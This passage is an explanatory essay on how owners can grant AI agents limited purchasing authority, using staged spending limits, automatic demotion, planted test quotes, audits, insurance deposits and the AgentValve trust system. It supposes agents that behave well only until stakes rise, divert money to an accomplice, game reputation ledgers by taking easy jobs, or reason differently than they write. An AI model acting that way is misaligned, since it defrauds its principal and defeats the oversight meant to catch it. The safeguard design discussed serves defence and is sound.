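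Keeping machines out of moral roles has also become harder since 2018. When a woman asks a chatbot whether she owes her sister an apology, either answer takes a side. Its developer could make it decline to answer, but then she might get no help with a decision that matters to her. Somebody has to decide which response is best, and requiring the response to be "safe" isn't enough to decide that. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want her to make the moral decision herself, partly because people who leave such decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Landes and colleagues found that an LLM's recommendation was as persuasive without reasons as with good ones, which gives this worry some support.

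### What reputation can add

Reputation can make other approaches to machine ethics work better. Client feedback can reveal problems with a rule that looks sensible, such as a ban on payment without a purchase order that stops an agent from paying for an emergency repair. An agent that learns from judgements can also learn from a rating that explains what went wrong, provided that someone checks whether the rating was fair. If training has left an agent with an imperfect character, the prospect of losing work gives it another reason to behave well while people are watching.

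But the mechanic's customers needed to believe that many mechanics would make the right repair even if it hurt their reputations. To believe the same of AI advisers, users would need evidence other than ratings, such as tests of whether an adviser still gives correct advice when that advice looks suspicious and could hurt its record. Developers would also have to train advisers to give such advice, which they can't do by rewarding good ratings alone.

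The software adviser could therefore have a rule to tell clients every fault it finds, and an independent engineer could check a random sample of its recommendations against the software. Clients' ratings would still help show whether the adviser was clear, prompt and worth its fee. If its ratings fell while the engineer kept finding its advice correct, its principal should look at how it delivers bad news before changing what it recommends.

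## How much authority should a good record earn?

A delegator can start an agent on small jobs, watch it closely, and let it do more as evidence of its reliability grows. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. In their February 2026 framework, agents that have earned little trust face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory human oversight, while agents with strong reputations work with little intervention. Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole.

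### A purchasing agent's first limit

Suppose the owner of the invoice firm also wants an AI agent to buy supplies. It compares quotes, picks a supplier and places the order, which saves her about £10 of her time. The most she can lose on an order is its price, if she pays and nothing arrives. Coleman's formula, rearranged, gives the largest loss worth risking:

L = G × P/(1 − P).

With G at £10, the limit is £10 if she thinks the agent has a 50% chance of handling the order well, £90 at 90% and £490 at 98%.

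A new agent's Beta score of 0.5 would justify a limit of £10, which buys very little, so at first she approves every order herself. After 50 good proposals the score is 51/52, which would justify a limit of £510. But the agent earned that score while she was checking every proposal, so she sets the first limit at £100. She also needs a weekly limit, because otherwise the agent could place fifty £100 orders in a day. She checks deliveries every Friday, so she could lose up to a week's spending before noticing anything wrong.

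| Stage | Orders the agent can place alone | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | None | 50 good proposals, and every planted bad quote rejected |
| Small orders | Up to £100 each and £300 a week, from approved suppliers | 100 orders matched to deliveries, and a clean independent audit |
| Regular orders | Up to £500 each and £1,500 a week, from approved suppliers | No higher stage |

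An agent shouldn't be able to promote itself to greater authority. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that each promotion cover one skill and require both evidence and a person's recorded approval, while demotion is automatic. The main evidence for promotion is the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct, which must be low and lower than it was three periods earlier. Taken literally, this rule would block an agent that never needed correcting, because its share of corrected outputs can't fall below zero. The paper's small pilot measured the quality of an AI system's answers, so it doesn't show whether the promotion rule picks the right agents.

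The owner also decides in advance what will reduce the agent's authority.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A supplier delivers late through its own fault | No change for the agent, but a note on the supplier's record |
| The agent overpays and can't justify it | Back to the £100 limit while she checks earlier orders |
| The agent gets a new model, prompt or tool | Back to proposals until it passes the planted-quote tests again |
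| The agent pays an unapproved supplier or alters a record | All its permissions stop at once |

*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar automatic demotion for coding agents when a model upgrade makes results worse. Tomašev and colleagues want "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's permissions, and any it has passed to other agents, if its reputation suddenly drops. The owner should check that her software lets her cancel permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users change or withdraw permissions after granting them, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

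Some actions need her approval however good the record is. These include any order above £500, a change to a supplier's bank details, a loan, a contract longer than a year, and any increase in the agent's own authority. The list has to be short. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading, and that a person who has no real control may be there only to take the blame. She could reasonably leave off orders that the firm can return for a refund. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly lets a supervised agent act without approval if the action is reversible or its harm can be limited.

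### Two thousand small orders and one large one

After 1,999 good orders averaging £50, the agent's Beta score is 2,000/2,001. The formula then gives a limit of £20,000, the price of a packing machine the firm wants. Letting the agent buy the machine on its own would still be a mistake.

Reordering tape and boxes doesn't show whether the agent can judge a machine's specifications or negotiate a warranty. Small orders also can't rule out an agent that behaves well only until the stakes are high enough. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this agent would divert £20,000 to an accomplice but wouldn't risk its position for £50. The expected loss on the machine is then £400, so even if the agent saved the owner £200 worth of research, she would do better to spend an hour checking the purchase herself.

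A failed £50 order costs as much as the agent saves on five good ones. If the £20,000 purchase failed, the loss would wipe out everything the agent had saved the firm.

The owner can still use the agent for part of the job. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can check each part. The agent could collect quotes, which she can verify by telephoning the manufacturers. She could then choose the machine and have a third party hold the payment until it works.

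### Which records are hardest to game?

Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to record reputation. The first is a permanent ledger of completed tasks, with details such as whether the agent met its deadline and followed its instructions. Nobody can quietly delete a failure, but the ledger can still contain false entries, as with the ERC-8004 ratings. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that an agent can exploit the ledger by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. It would be more useful if it also listed the jobs an agent had declined.

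Another approach is a "web of trust", in which organisations sign credentials for particular skills. A trade association might certify that the purchasing agent can recognise forged safety certificates. This makes it harder to pass off a thousand easy orders as evidence of expertise, provided the association tested the agent and isn't just selling credentials.

Behavioural metrics instead measure how an agent works, including whether it follows safety procedures and explains its decisions clearly. They could expose an agent that got a good price by skipping required checks. But a model can easily write clear explanations, so the owner should give more weight to whether the agent followed the procedures.

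### Limiting what a fake reputation can cost

The purchasing agent also has to decide how far to trust suppliers, some of which may be AI agents with thousands of fake ratings. *AgentValve*, a payment system described in October 2026, limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk if a supplier's reputation is false, without trying to calculate the supplier's true reputation.

Each participant trusts others it has dealt with for a fixed amount. Suppose the purchasing agent trusts a printer for £60 and a box maker for £40. The printer trusts a new packaging supplier for £30, and the box maker trusts it for £20. The agent can then pay the supplier up to £50, made up of the printer's £30 and the box maker's £20. If the supplier created 10,000 false identities that each trusted it for a million pounds, the limit would stay at £50 because no honest participant trusts those identities.

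The limit covers all honest buyers together. While a payment is awaiting feedback, the system reserves the trust behind it, so another buyer can't rely on the same £50. If the purchasing agent is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the agent's direct trust in the supplier rises by the amount it paid. If the agent reports a bad experience, every link that supported the payment loses the amount it carried. The agent would then also trust the printer £30 less, since the printer had vouched for a cheat.

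The researchers tested a prototype on a private test blockchain. They built a network from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents from January to August 2026, treating every past payment as a sign of trust. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and they attached up to 10,000 false identities to it. For comparison, they tested two policies that set spending limits from a supplier's total positive ratings or total reported sales. Under both, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of false identities, while under AgentValve it didn't grow. The comparison policies had no ceiling, so they were easy to beat. The test mainly confirms that the software enforces the mathematical limit it was designed to enforce.

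The protection also blocks honest payments. AgentValve allowed between 13 and 50 of 100 test payments between connected owners, depending on how many chains of trust it could combine and how long each chain could be. Another 44 would have failed under any setting, because the owners between buyer and seller didn't trust one another enough to support the payment. In a simulated market with 8,192 participants and many more links, nearly all payments went through under the looser settings. Approving a payment between parties with direct trust cost about 4 to 21 cents.

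AgentValve limits the loss at any one moment but not the total over time. If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the system treats the payment as neutral and releases the trust. With a monthly deadline, a supplier whose faults took more than a month to appear could take £50 every month, or £600 a year. A patient cheat could also deliver good packaging until buyers trusted it with much more.

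### What other evidence adds

An independent audit can find problems the owner wouldn't notice, such as an agent that favours suppliers who pay its principal a commission. Suppose an auditor picks 30 orders at random and compares each with the other quotes available. If the agent overpays on 10% of orders, there is a 4% chance that all 30 will look fine. If it overpays on 1%, the chance is 74%. A clean audit is therefore good evidence against frequent overpayment, but not against an occasional large theft. The owner or the marketplace should choose the auditor, because an auditor who wants more work from the agent's principal has a reason to be lenient.

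Unannounced checks can cover situations that rarely come up. The owner might send the agent an inflated quote from an invented supplier, or a forged message asking it to change a bank account. These checks work only if the agent can't tell them from ordinary business.

She should test herself in the same way. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting known errors in the work she reviews. If she normally corrects 1% of the agent's proposals but catches only two of ten planted errors, the agent's real error rate is probably closer to 5%.

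Examining a model's internal workings might reveal a plan to steal before the agent acts on it, which a record of past orders can't do. But Tomašev and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what happens inside it, and that clients of a proprietary model usually see only its inputs and outputs. The owner would have to rely on the developer, or on an auditor with access. She would also need to know how often the auditor's method finds deception in models that are known to deceive. Secure hardware can provide a simpler check, by confirming that the agent is still running the software version that earned its record.

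Deposits and insurance compensate the owner for losses that the other evidence failed to prevent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a deposit that pays out automatically. The company that provides the agent makes a precise promise, for example that the agent will never pay an unapproved merchant or exceed £100 per payment, and deposits money to back it. Software logs the agent's actions. If the owner makes a claim, an independent verifier checks the log against the promise. The company loses the claim if it fails to produce an intact log within three days, so it gains nothing by destroying the log.

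In tests on recorded agent runs, the system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations, or 79.8% when the agents' software kept better records. It did best on attacks that tricked an agent into an action such as sending money to the wrong person, catching more than 90% of them. On customer-service tasks it caught fewer than 20% with ordinary records, because customers often gave their consent in conversation and the log didn't capture it in a form the verifier could check. The promise also has to be one that a program can test, such as a limit of £100 rather than "buy good boxes".

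*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates jobs that risk only the agent's fee from jobs where the agent handles the client's money. In the first case, a third party can hold the fee until the work is done. In the second, an insurer would charge a premium, perhaps require a deposit from the agent's provider, and repay the client if something went wrong. Some of these researchers work for companies in this market.

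A premium is also evidence of how risky an insurer thinks an agent is. An insurer that charges £20 to cover a £1,000 order presumably thinks the chance of losing the money is below 2%, but it may be guessing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that traditional insurers lack data on how the models behave, and that their records of past claims go out of date too quickly as agents change. Some cover is already on sale, and ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. An owner with full cover also has less reason to check what her agent buys.

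### Newcomers, privacy and appeals

Each of these safeguards has drawbacks, often for honest newcomers. To join AgentValve, a new supplier can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of trust in return. A supplier that pays £50 and earns a 5% profit has to sell £1,000 worth of goods to recover the fee. Like other entry fees, it is hardest on honest suppliers with little cash. The owner's proposal stage is easier on newcomers because they pay no fee, though it takes some of her time.

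Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good" if only rich clients can afford careful checks. They want a minimum standard of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions.

More detailed records are better evidence, but they reveal more. If the purchasing agent's orders were public, competitors could see what the firm buys and how much it pays. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system publishes only short codes that reveal whether someone has altered the log, though the verifier sees the log itself during a claim. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an agent prove that no order exceeded £100 without disclosing the orders. These proofs take extra computing, so they make more sense for valuable contracts than for small orders such as envelopes.

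If most clients used the same rating provider, one mistake by that provider could leave an agent with almost no work, and the provider could charge agents heavily to be rated. AgentValve has no central scorer, but a few participants can still become very important. In an AgentValve experiment on the Ethereum network, removing the most important link disconnected about 12% of the pairs that had been connected. The owner can protect herself a little by keeping her own records and comparing ratings from more than one source.

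Automatic penalties make appeals essential. Across their tests, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the runs without a violation. Suppose a marketplace used the system to demote agents, its error rates stayed the same, and 1% of runs broke a rule. In 1,000 runs, it would catch about 6 of the 10 violations and wrongly accuse agents in about 66 other runs, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Violations were far more common in the tests than they would be in ordinary business, and real error rates may differ, but when an offence is rare, many accusations will be false unless the detector is extremely accurate.

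The marketplace could still freeze an agent's payments as soon as an alarm sounds, because a short delay usually does less harm than a theft. It should then give the agent's principal the evidence and have someone other than the original rater review it quickly. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar process for disputed work. The agent puts down a deposit before starting, and a client who challenges the result has to match it. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides. A small firm with a valid complaint may not be able to afford the matching deposit, so the marketplace could waive it for small claims.

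The reviewer also has to decide who was at fault. An agent that followed a dishonest principal's instructions shouldn't get the same mark as one that misread an invoice, and an agent whose supplier went bankrupt may deserve no mark. Tomašev and colleagues would let an error discovered after the dispute deadline change the agent's reputation retroactively. The same should apply when a complaint turns out to be false, and the marketplace should send the correction to every client and rating provider that received the original mark.
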